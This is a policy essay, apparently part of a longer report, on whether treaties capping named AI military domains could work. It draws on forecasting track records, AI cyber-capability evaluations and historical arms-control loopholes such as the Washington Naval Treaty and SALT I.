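In December 1898 the Russian government proposed a ban on dropping explosives from balloons as one topic for a peace conference at The Hague. Armies had used balloons on a small scale, and people were already speculating about future aircraft, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*.

Bombing from balloons had gone badly so far. The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) describes an Austrian attack on Venice in 1849 with paper balloons, some of which drifted back and exploded over the Austrians. William Crozier, an American army captain and delegate at The Hague, argued in his official report that nobody could aim such weapons, so their bombs might hit people uninvolved in the fighting without helping the attacker. But he expected the technology to improve,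 and a crew that could steer its aircraft and aim its bombs might avoid both problems, so he proposed that the ban last only five years.

Later writers disagree about whether he wanted a permanent ban. One commentary says he tried hard to get one, while another says the Americans were perhaps the most active opponents of permanence. The five-year proposal fits the second account better.

The delegates accepted the time limit and extended the ban to "other new methods of similar nature", because they did not know what might replace the balloon. The ban included no inspection or enforcement (*Cabinet* magazine, 2003). In *Aerial Bombardment*, Royse (1928) thought agreement was possible only because the free balloon was "practically worthless for bombing purposes". He claimed that no state in modern history had voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage.

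By the second Hague conference, in 1907, the ban had lapsed and steerable airships had arrived. France, the leading air power, opposed a renewal, while Britain and the United States, which had almost no military aircraft, supported one. Of the 44 states, 27 adopted it, and France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan were among those that refused. *The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey* cites a newspaper dispatch reporting that an Italian airship bombed a town near Tripoli during that war, killing four noncombatants and wounding ten. Crozier had feared this kind of harm, but Italy had not joined the renewed ban.

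The new declaration applied only to wars in which every belligerent had joined it, and there has never been such a war. In May 1942 the US War Department announced that it "will not be observed". The declaration is still formally in force because it was to run until the end of a third peace conference, which never met. The United States and China are still parties. Ukraine, which is not a party, attacked Russian oil refineries in 2025 with cheap balloons that carried explosives and satellite navigation.

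Crozier was right that aircraft would improve. His time limit on the ban let governments reconsider it once they knew more, but by then some of them had airships and no longer wanted a ban. A temporary cap on a domain of AI could end the same way, with the leading state refusing to renew it once the tools worked.

### Seventy-six percent

The most thorough test of military forecasts is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory. It tests 81 predictions about ground warfare in roughly 2020, taken from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, an officers' study and an adventure novel. One was that swarms of armed drones would destroy numerous ground targets, and another was that soldiers would carry palm-sized drones.

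Ten senior Army scientists then scored the predictions from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A prediction counted as true if any advanced country had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. Scientists could skip subjects outside their expertise, but every prediction got at least four scores. Where the scores differed, Kott and Perconti settled on the prevailing answer, giving extra weight to the scientists who knew most about the subject.

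The average was 0.76. Predictions about sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) found a similar gap in 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. A panel judged about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication correct, but half or fewer in every other field, including defense. Albright attributed this to the fact that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

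These scores depend heavily on the counting rule. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which only 14 percent of long-term technology forecasts succeeded. That study counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened close to the predicted date, within a margin of 30 percent of the forecast period. A prediction made in 2000 for 2020 would have to come true between 2014 and 2026. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, any year up to 2020 would count. The two scores therefore don't show that military forecasters are better than others.

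Some of the 81 predictions were also easy, such as one from a book published in 2000 that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield. Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder, similarly argues that it is hard to tell foresight from common knowledge in the scores for Kahn and Wiener, because nobody recorded how likely informed people at the time thought each event was.

A forecast's method may matter more than its time horizon. Bryce Space and Technology's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* found that forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and that forecasts for more than twenty years ahead were no less accurate than shorter ones. Negotiators who drew up a list by asking generals and engineers would be relying on expert opinion, the less accurate method.

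### A forecaster grades himself

The prediction about computers comes from a book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. He rated how far 29 military technologies would advance by 2020. "Moderate" meant that performance would improve by up to a couple of tens of percent, "high" meant roughly 50 to 100 percent, and "revolutionary" meant that the technology would make important new things possible on the battlefield. He was arguing against the many American strategists who then expected a revolution in warfare.

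In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, O'Hanlon (2018) rated the same technologies again, based on what had happened. The table compares his two sets of ratings.

| Rating in 2000 | Technologies | Same in 2018 | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 19 | 7 | 3 |

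O'Hanlon kept 19 of his 29 ratings, or 66 percent, and in a companion paper (O'Hanlon 2018) he calls his estimates mostly correct. But a forecaster who had rated everything "moderate" would have matched 24 of the 29 revised ratings, or 83 percent, because most technologies change slowly. That forecaster would have missed all three technologies that O'Hanlon now considers revolutionary (computer hardware, computer software and robotics). O'Hanlon calls his categories subjective and was marking his own work, so the exact counts don't mean much. Still, they show how a forecaster can score well by expecting little change.

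O'Hanlon admits that he underestimated robotics, which he had rated "high", because he looked at technologies one at a time. Smaller computers and other components improved together, which made drones far more useful. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American forces also had urgent reasons to arm them. Negotiators who considered AI domain by domain could make the same mistake.

The other failure was cyber vulnerability. O'Hanlon correctly predicted revolutionary progress in computers, but he did not adequately foresee how exposed armed forces would become by relying on them. He now thinks this vulnerability may be the most consequential development of the period. Yet in Kott and Perconti's test, predictions about cyber and electronic warfare scored 0.94. Forecasters in the 1990s knew that computer viruses and jammers were coming, but at least one of the best informed did not see how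 much they would matter.

Even in 2018, O'Hanlon could not say how much this weakness would harm an army, because no two comparable powers had fought a war that tested it. Partly for the same reason, Kott and Perconti scored whether a technology existed rather than its impact. The best scores therefore come from forecasts of which technologies will exist. Negotiators have more need for forecasts of which will be decisive, and those often go untested until a major war.

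### The inventions of 1937

In 1937 President Franklin Roosevelt endorsed a study by a government committee, *Technological Trends and National Policy*. Time's *Whither Technology?* put its length at 450,000 words and named the sociologist William Ogburn as its director. The study picked out thirteen inventions that the country should examine immediately:

- **Farming and materials:** the mechanical cotton picker, tray agriculture (growing crops without soil), plastics, synthetic rubber, fibers made from cellulose, and gasoline made from coal.
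- **Homes and transport:** air conditioning, prefabricated houses, automobile trailers, and aircraft that could climb and descend steeply.
- **Electronics:** television, the photoelectric cell, and the sending of pictures by wire or radio.

Most of these became common. The thirteen did not include nuclear weapons, radar or penicillin, although the United States and Britain developed all three within eight years. *The Big Change* (Allen, 1952) describes how wartime money sped up their development. Alexander Fleming had described penicillin in 1929, so the committee could have known about it.

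This is only a limited failure of military forecasting, because Ogburn's committee was interested in social effects such as lost jobs and overcrowded roads, and its long report may discuss some of the missing technologies outside the main list. But a reader in 1937 who used the list of thirteen as a guide to what would matter most would have been prepared for television but not for the atomic bomb.

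### Eighteen out of twenty

Scoring a forecast by the share of listed technologies that appear does not account for technologies missing from the list. If a committee lists twenty military technologies and eighteen appear within twenty years, its score is 90 percent, even if a technology that nobody listed wins a war during the same period.

Counting the omission would barely lower the committee's score, since it named eighteen of the nineteen technologies that appeared, or 95 percent. The failure shows only when the grader weights each technology by its importance. If each of the eighteen added one unit of military advantage and the missing one added thirty, the committee foresaw 18 of 48 units, or 38 percent. A treaty that capped all twenty technologies on the committee's list would have left the decisive one legal.

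Scores like Kott and Perconti's measure how often the things people list turn out to be real, but negotiators trying to cover *D*, the set of decisive domains, need to know how often people fail to list things that matter. The omissions are probably not random, because forecasters write down what they can describe, and a better tank is easier to describe than a kind of weapon that nobody has built.

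Kott and Perconti acknowledge most of this. They say that not counting unforeseen technologies is perhaps a far more profound limitation than the others they discuss, and they warn that a country could suffer a "catastrophic surprise". Their list also excluded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and purely naval and air technology, which removed several areas where a surprise might decide a war.

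A better test would start with the technologies that mattered and search earlier forecasts for them. The cases above suggest the results would be mixed. O'Hanlon expected considerable progress in robotics but not the extent of cyber vulnerability, and the 1937 list included neither radar nor the atomic bomb. These cases were chosen with hindsight and are too few to estimate a failure rate.

### Ten years' warning

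Optimists can reply that negotiators don't need to forecast the distant future, because most major weapons exist as prototypes at least a decade before they matter. Navies had aircraft carriers by 1922, about twenty years before the great carrier battles. Kott writes in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (War on the Rocks) that a major American weapons program commonly takes about two decades to go from concept to service, after ten or more years of basic science.

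He also finds that weapon performance follows steady trends. He measured how much energy everything from bowmen to tanks could direct at a target, relative to its own mass and the time taken. Since the 1830s that figure has doubled about every 15 years. The trend continues because a new technology takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits. A forecaster can therefore extend the trend without knowing which weapon comes next, but negotiators writing a closed list have to name the weapon.

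The submarine supports the optimists' view that decisive technologies can be foreseen, though it may be too neat an example. The introduction to *Aerial Bombardment*, by a US Navy captain, J. O. Fisher, quotes a British Admiralty warning from 1803 that the American inventor Robert Fulton had stayed under water in a vessel for seven hours. In October 1805 Fulton blew up a ship in front of the British prime minister, William Pitt. Earl St Vincent had called Pitt a fool for encouraging him, since the method could deprive Britain of its command of the seas. Fisher thought submarines nearly did so in the First World War.

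St Vincent foresaw both the weapon and its importance more than a century early. But at the time he had no way to show that Fulton's submarine deserved more attention than other strange machines. In 1812 Russia built a large shark-shaped balloon to bomb Napoleon's army, but it never rose above 13 meters. A treaty that listed every prototype of the period would have included both the submarine and the balloon. Looking at prototypes reduces omissions but makes the list longer and gives little idea of which entries will matter.

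The atomic bomb is a clear exception. The Irish Times' *Future imperfect* quotes the physicist Ernest Rutherford, the first person to split an atom, dismissing hopes of power from atoms as "moonshine". Physicists discovered in 1939 that splitting uranium atoms could release enough energy for a weapon, and the United States used the bomb in 1945. Allen thinks the work might have taken a generation in peacetime. That supports the optimists' view, because few projects get a world war and billions of dollars behind them. But a government that expected a decisive advantage might pay for another such project.

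If the parties to a treaty on new weapons had met every five years, the term of the first balloon ban, delegates in 1935 would have had no reason to list a uranium bomb. In 1940 they would have known of a laboratory discovery but no prototype, and by the end of 1945 the bomb had already destroyed two cities.

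## Can anyone predict which domains AI will master?

Forecasts about weapons can take decades to test, but many AI forecasts concern exam scores or specific tasks, so researchers can check them within a few years. These checks show how well people predict what AI will master. They answer only part of the negotiators' question, because a domain belongs in *D* only if AI can master it and that mastery would win a war.

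### A 2 percent chance of gold

In 2022 a forecasting tournament brought together 169 people. Some were experts on subjects such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They had to say when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

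Both groups also underestimated AI on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. On average, superforecasters gave the four results a probability of 9.7 percent and experts gave them 24.6 percent. The four errors may have a single cause, since large language models improved in all of these areas at the same time.

The forecasters overestimated progress in removing carbon dioxide from the air. The median expert expected machines to capture 600,000 tons in 2024, but the real figure was about 10,000. Negotiators therefore can't correct expert forecasts by assuming that every technology will arrive sooner than predicted.

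Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Even the group's median forecast did not clearly beat it. Bryce found that trends also did better than expert opinion in older technology forecasts. But a trend needs a series of measurements, which negotiators are unlikely to have for a domain that nobody has thought to test.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 percent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33 percent by the time the institute published these forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The jump is smaller than it looks, because the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five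 of them. As a reader commented under the article, the four best earlier models had each solved one, which made three different problems in total.

It also isn't clear whether negotiators should listen to experts or superforecasters. Superforecasters were more skeptical than experts in 2022, but in spring 2026 they expected AI to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours sooner than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median date for AI to complete such tasks 80 percent of the time was 2028 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts.

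*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* makes it possible to compare fields. Epoch AI, a research group, analyzed predictions that 421 people made about AI's scores at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030, so these forecasters were readier than most people to predict rapid progress. The scores in brackets include o3, an OpenAI model whose results came out during the survey.

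| Field tested | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems | 55% (72%) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were furthest off in cybersecurity. Epoch AI suspects that some respondents ignored the existing trend and that others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny. The same forecasters gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. These forecasters already worried about AI, yet they underestimated it in two of the fields that matter most to armed forces.

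### Which tasks fell first

Drafters need to know which domains AI will master first, even if they can't know the dates. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrow tasks. The median respondent expected AI to fold laundry as well as a person within 5.5 years, and to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, within 35 years. By February 2023 it had done neither. AI's gold-medal result at the mathematics olympiad came about two and a half years later, which suggests 35 years was far too long, although the two contests differ.

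Levermore (2023) scored all 32 forecasts. He judged that AI had mastered ten of the tasks by February 2023, and that the researchers had expected about nine. The total was close, but text generation and coding had advanced faster than forecast, and game playing and robotics more slowly. The table groups his results by whether the researchers had given each task at least an even chance of being mastered by then.

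| Forecast in 2016 | Mastered | Not mastered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least an even chance | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Less than an even chance | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Total | 10 | 22 | 32 |

If a drafter in 2016 had capped the eight tasks in the top row, the caps would have covered four of the ten tasks that AI mastered and missed six, including transcribing speech and writing simple computer code. The other four caps would have fallen on tasks that AI still could not do, such as folding laundry. Covering four is better than guessing, since eight tasks picked at random would have included 2.5 of the ten on average. Levermore also found that the forecasts became much less accurate when he shuffled the dates among the tasks, so the researchers knew something about the order. His judgments about which tasks AI has mastered are partly subjective, and he thinks the true number could be anywhere from seven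 to fifteen.

None of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey involved computer security. AI Impacts added one in its 2023 survey. It asked when AI could find and patch a flaw in a widely used open-source program (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The 2016 survey was not meant to list military domains, so the gap is not a failure, but a drafter who had borrowed its task list would have left out cyber operations.

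Surveys of this kind are also unstable. Grace and colleagues report that 15 of 18 forecasts had moved later since 2016, yet 21 of 32 moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. The wording of a question can matter even more. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, those asked to name the year when machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task put it 17 years away. The figure was 34 years for those asked to give probabilities for fixed years. Experts can also disagree widely on the same question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it an 81 percent chance and another quarter only 30 percent.

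### Sixteen minutes to eight hours

Official lists included cyber operations well before AI was good at them. OpenAI made cybersecurity one of its four tracked risks in 2023. The *Fourth progress report* of the AI Security Institute, a British government body, lists cybersecurity among the areas in which the institute tested models in April 2024, when the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. No model could complete the institute's expert-level tasks before April 2025.

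People had much more trouble predicting the speed. The AI Security Institute measures the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat both trends, and the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend.

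The institute puts an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there takes 4.9 doublings, which is 39 months at the November rate or 23 months at the February rate. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to establish the model's limit, and the institute had timed few human experts on them. Even so, a negotiator who had planned around the November estimate would have expected to wait years for a result that came in about six months.

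Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and completed 22 steps on average. It could not finish a second simulation, of an industrial network, but a newer version of the same model did so by May, a change that negotiators would have missed if they watched only for new product names.

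Outside analysis supports the claim of a jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests and estimated that Mythos was roughly 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months.

None of this shows that AI cyber tools have become decisive. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview started with access to them. The AI Security Institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike" would have to work against many such systems at once.

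### A by-product of better code

Whether Anthropic set out to build a cyber weapon matters for domain caps, and the company says it did not. *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's security researchers, who called the model's skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* likewise reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. Anthropic's technical description of the model mentions a leap on many tests, which fits this explanation. However, all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, and the large amounts of code a model learns from probably include a good deal about security.

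If the account is right, a laboratory could break a cyber cap without trying to, and would find out only when it tested the finished model. Inspectors who looked for a cyber weapons program would find a company improving its programming assistant. To be sure of staying under the cap, the company might have to hold back coding ability in general, which would greatly harm civilian software development. It could instead train the model to refuse to attack networks, but a government that owned the model could leave out that training.

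The same general improvements may also have raised AI's ability in domains that nobody was testing. A model that reasons better over long tasks might be better at planning a supply operation or a campaign of embargoes. The institute detected Mythos Preview's jump in cyber ability because it had spent years building tests for that domain. An equal jump in an untested domain would have gone unnoticed.

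These links could help a defender of domain caps, because they make prediction easier. Epoch AI notes that scores in computer use, mathematics and coding tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying ability. Forecasters could then follow one trend as a warning for many domains. The laundry forecast suggests this method has limits, since robotics lagged while text and code advanced.

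A generality limit might also reduce the surprises. Mythos Preview is a general model, so an effective limit would have forbidden it, and states would then have to develop cyber tools on purpose. But the limit would still permit a system that only writes software. If cyber skill comes with coding skill, that system could become a cyber weapon, and coding and cyber would need a single cap.

Skills within a single named domain can advance at different speeds. Epoch AI finds that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in turning known software flaws into working attacks, but less certainly an advance in finding flaws. In April and May 2026, 21 large organizations recorded far more serious flaws than usual, but Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily checked program,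 Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. A cap on how fast a system finds flaws, like the hypothetical one in the opening section, could therefore have missed the larger part of the advance.

### OpenAI drops persuasion

AI developers and government testers keep their own lists of dangerous abilities, and comparing them shows whether well-informed people agree on what to watch. OpenAI's 2023 list had four entries: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Epoch AI, the company removed persuasion in April 2025. The 421 forecasters had given a 40 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its persuasion rating that year, but nobody could score the forecast once the category was gone.

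The British institute instead widened its coverage. The areas it named for its April 2024 tests were cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. By December 2025 its main trends report also covered human influence, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). One of the best-informed public bodies thus reported on persuasion as a major trend in the same year that one of the best-informed companies stopped tracking it as a severe risk. The persuasion experiments described earlier, which the institute helped fund, later found that AI could beat champion debaters.

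The two lists serve different purposes, which may explain part of the disagreement. A company can drop a category because it prefers to handle the problem through its rules for users, and a public body can study a subject without thinking it catastrophic. Treaty parties would have even more varied purposes. If they relied on developers to measure a capped domain, they would also need the developers to promise to keep measuring it.

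Military analysts have also tried to rank the dangers. In 2024 the British government commissioned a one-month study from RAND Europe on the strategic effects of military AI. The team drew on about 200 publications and interviewed more than 50 officials, industry experts and researchers. In the resulting report, *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) call "deep uncertainty" about AI's impacts one of their most important findings. They think an initial ranking is possible if governments revise it as evidence improves.

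RAND's summary of the study places four issues among the most critical:

- manipulation of information, including deepfakes that could mislead commanders in a crisis;
- new powers for non-state groups, at worst including biological weapons;
- AI's linked effects on the balance of offense and defense, on escalation and on nuclear deterrence;
- the possible arrival of AGI.

Only information manipulation resembles a domain a drafter could cap. The other three concern who has AI, how rivals react to each other, and how general the systems are. The ranking might help a defense ministry decide what to study, but a negotiator would struggle to turn it into *L*. The summary also says that public discussion focuses on autonomous weapons and AGI and neglects other subjects. Negotiators who started from the best-known dangers would probably repeat that bias.

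### How much warning is enough?

Negotiators may not need long forecasts. They could start with a short list, test AI systems continually, and add a domain when AI's test results in it began to improve. On this view, it would not matter that experts in 2016 overlooked computer security, as long as somebody noticed the improvement before it became dangerous.

The best support for this argument comes from cyber. The British institute was testing models for cyber skills two years before any model completed its simulated network attack, and models began to manage expert-level tasks about a year before one did. Governments that had agreed in advance to act on such results would have had time to talk.

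The amount of warning would have depended on the threshold for adding a domain to the treaty. Suppose the treaty added a domain once a model completed half the steps of a standard simulation. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 of the 32 steps, and Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in April, so this threshold would have given two months' warning. Adding the domain after the first success on an expert-level task would have given about a year, but that rule would also add domains where progress then stalled, restricting useful work each time.

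Even a year is a short time for diplomacy, and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for years without producing a binding treaty. A list that had to change within months would need a procedure faster than a new negotiation, and governments would have to accept that procedure before they knew which of their own programs it might restrict.

The alarm also depends on testers having access to the models. Anthropic let the British institute test Mythos Preview, but a military laboratory with a promising secret tool would have strong reasons to refuse. Tests of commercial models could still give a rough warning if secret tools were no more than a few months ahead, though outsiders can't easily tell how large that lead is.

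Tests can also become too easy to measure further progress. The longest task in the institute's standard cyber set takes a human expert 12 hours, and the newest models in its May results were already near the limit of what the set could measure. The institute says it cannot tell from its evidence when AI will reach a particular threshold, and it is building harder tests with active defenders. For economic warfare, testers would first have to decide what to measure. They could score a system on how well it predicted the effects of past embargoes, but it might have read about those embargoes in training, and no government would let its economy be embargoed for a test.

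## What happens when only the named weapons are capped?

If a treaty capped AI for cyber operations but not for logistics, the states that signed it would still have the programmers, computers and money they had planned to use for cyber tools. They might return some of these to civilian work and put the rest into logistics. *Displacement* is the movement of money, talent and effort from a capped domain to an uncapped one. If enough effort moves, the cap could speed up the development of a decisive tool in a domain that nobody was worried about.

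No treaty has capped narrow military AI, so the evidence must come from other weapons. In 1919, 1922 and 1972, governments signed treaties that limited some weapons by name and left substitutes unrestricted. The substitutes grew each time, but they might have grown without any treaty. A treaty is more likely to have contributed if a state was already spending on the capped weapon, and so had effort to redirect, and if its work on the substitute changed once the cap began.

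### Cruisers just under the limit

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922 to prevent an arms race at sea. Histclo's *Washington Naval Conference (1921-22)* lists the total battleship tonnage each country could keep: 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The table gives the American limits for each kind of ship.

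| Kind of ship | Total for the US fleet | Largest single ship |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers | 525,000 tons | 35,000 tons |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 tons | 27,000 tons |
| Cruisers, destroyers and submarines | No limit | 10,000 tons |

A navy could therefore build as many cruisers as its government would pay for, provided that none displaced more than 10,000 tons, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. The first two American classes designed under the treaty came in just below that limit. The *Pensacola* class carried ten 8-inch guns and could make 32 knots, when no American battleship could exceed 21, according to StMU Research Scholars, a university history site. The site concludes that the maximum size had in effect become the minimum.

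The treaty almost certainly shaped these designs, because naval architects were unlikely to have settled on about 9,900 tons for other reasons. Pen & Sword's *Warships After Washington* extends the point to very large destroyers and submarines. It is harder to say whether the treaty increased the number of cruisers. Navies needed cruisers to scout and protect trade, and would have built some in the 1920s anyway. The politicians who signed the treaty also wanted to save money by scrapping battleships, and any savings they returned to taxpayers could not fund cruisers.

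Governments took eight years to close most of the gap, by extending the limits to smaller warships in the London Naval Treaty of 1930. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* reports that the treaty allowed the United States and Britain 150,000 tons of destroyers each, Japan 105,500, and each of the three 52,700 tons of submarines. No destroyer could exceed 1,850 tons or carry a gun larger than 5 inches, which stopped anyone from building a bigger ship and calling it a destroyer. Cruisers were harder to limit because the three governments disagreed about how to define them and how many to allow. France and Italy opted out.

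The Washington Naval Treaty capped aircraft carriers, but the ceiling was so high that it encouraged navies to build them. The American allowance was enough for five carriers of the largest normal size. The treaty classed existing carriers as experimental, so governments could replace them at any age. It also let navies convert unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan the *Akagi* and *Kaga*, according to Naval Gazing (2018). The U.S. Navy's historians describe the incentive to convert hulls as "perhaps unintended", but the negotiators wrote a special clause for conversions, so they must at least have expected some.

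The conversion of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) into aircraft carriers is the clearest case of displacement among the shifts that followed the Washington treaty. Shipyards were already building the hulls when the treaty forbade finishing them as capital ships, so navies made them into carriers instead. Navies already had carriers in 1922 and would have built more without the treaty, but these might have come later or been smaller if admirals had needed to pay for large new hulls while still building battleships.

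### Did Versailles give Germany the rocket?

The Versailles Treaty of 1919 is probably a poor example of a loophole, though it is a popular one. In the popular version, told in PBS's *Ground War*, the treaty barred Germany from having heavy artillery but did not restrict rockets, so the German army began developing rockets as a legal alternative. That work led to the V-2, the first ballistic missile. Walter Dornberger, who ran the army's rocket program, supports part of this account in *The German V-2* (1963), where he wrote that the Germans wanted a superior weapon "which was not prohibited to them by the Treaty of Versailles".

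Michael Neufeld, a historian at the National Air and Space Museum, disagrees. In an interview for the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), he said the treaty's omission of rockets was "unimportant", "contrary to entrenched mythology". He had called the story a popular myth in an earlier article.

*Engineering Consent* (Petersen, 2005), a doctoral dissertation that Neufeld commented on in draft, is slightly closer to the popular view. It calls the treaty's omission of rockets "an added bonus" for Karl Becker, the ordnance officer who started the program, but places the program within Germany's wider secret rearmament. By the fall of 1928, the defense minister was stockpiling weapons and training an illegally large army in the Soviet Union. An army already breaking the treaty had less need of a legal weapon. When Becker presented the rocket to senior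 officers in December 1930, he proposed it partly as a way to deliver poison gas, which the treaty strictly forbade. One of the officers, Colonel Erich Karlewski, listed the rocket, remote guidance and infrared rays as possible sources of the revolutionary invention that would liberate Germany. He based his reasoning on military surprise, not on the treaty's wording.

The dates also count against the popular version. When the army built its first test stand in 1932, the program had a core of four men. Dornberger says that construction of Peenemünde, the research center on the Baltic coast, began in August 1936 and that the center employed almost 17,000 people by 1943. Hitler had openly repudiated the treaty's limits on the German army in 1935, so this expansion came when the army was free to buy as many heavy guns as it could afford.

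The German army still wanted rockets, for technical reasons. Dornberger was an artillery officer, and in March 1936 he set the V-2's requirements by comparison with the gun that had shelled Paris in the First World War. The gun fired 22 pounds of explosive up to 78 miles, but it was very heavy and "terribly inaccurate". He asked for a rocket that would carry a hundred times as much explosive twice as far. The Treaty of Versailles may have made officers more willing to listen to Becker around 1930, when his budget was tiny, but it explains little of the spending that produced a working missile.

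If the treaty did push Germany toward rockets, it helped the Allies during the war. Neufeld estimates that the V-2 killed about 5,000 people between September 1944 and March 1945, fewer than the Allies could kill in one night of bombing, and thinks Germany would have done better to buy ordinary aircraft. At least twice as many prisoners died making the missiles. Weapons and Warfare cites an American wartime survey that put the cost of producing V-weapons in 1944 and 1945, including the cheaper V-1 flying bomb, at the equivalent of 24,000 fighter planes. But Neufeld also estimates that the V-2 brought the intercontinental missile forward by as much as a decade. A substitute that wastes money in one war can become the most dangerous weapon of the next era once it carries a nuclear warhead.

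### Ten warheads, one launcher

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, an interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that froze the number of nuclear missile launchers for five years. A launcher is a silo for an intercontinental missile or a launch tube on a submarine. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the ceilings as 1,054 silos and 710 tubes for the United States, and 1,618 silos and up to 950 tubes for the Soviet Union.

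SALT I did not limit bombers or warheads. Both countries could therefore equip their missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. A country that replaced a single-warhead missile with one carrying ten would gain nine warheads without adding a launcher.

The Pentagon published yearly estimates of strategic warheads, including bombs on aircraft, which Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, reproduce.

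| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| October 1967 | 4,500 | 1,000 |
| December 1970 | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| Mid-1972 (SALT I) | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| Mid-1975 | 8,500 | 2,500 |
| September 1977 | 8,400 | 3,300 |
| January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 |

Under a freeze on launchers, the American warhead total rose by 58 percent in less than nine years and the Soviet total nearly tripled. The exact numbers are uncertain. Norris and Cochran's counts are higher than the Pentagon's public figures in every year, partly because the Pentagon kept some bomber weapons out of those figures. In December 1980 the British government told Parliament that the Soviet Union had about 8,500 warheads (Hansard 1980), but the government assumed that every missile carried the most warheads known for its type.

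The freeze cannot have caused the increase in American warheads by diverting effort from launchers, because the United States was putting hardly any effort into launchers. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the country had not added a strategic missile since 1967 and was already fitting MIRVs during the talks. The American warhead total had risen by 1,700 in the year and a half before the agreement.

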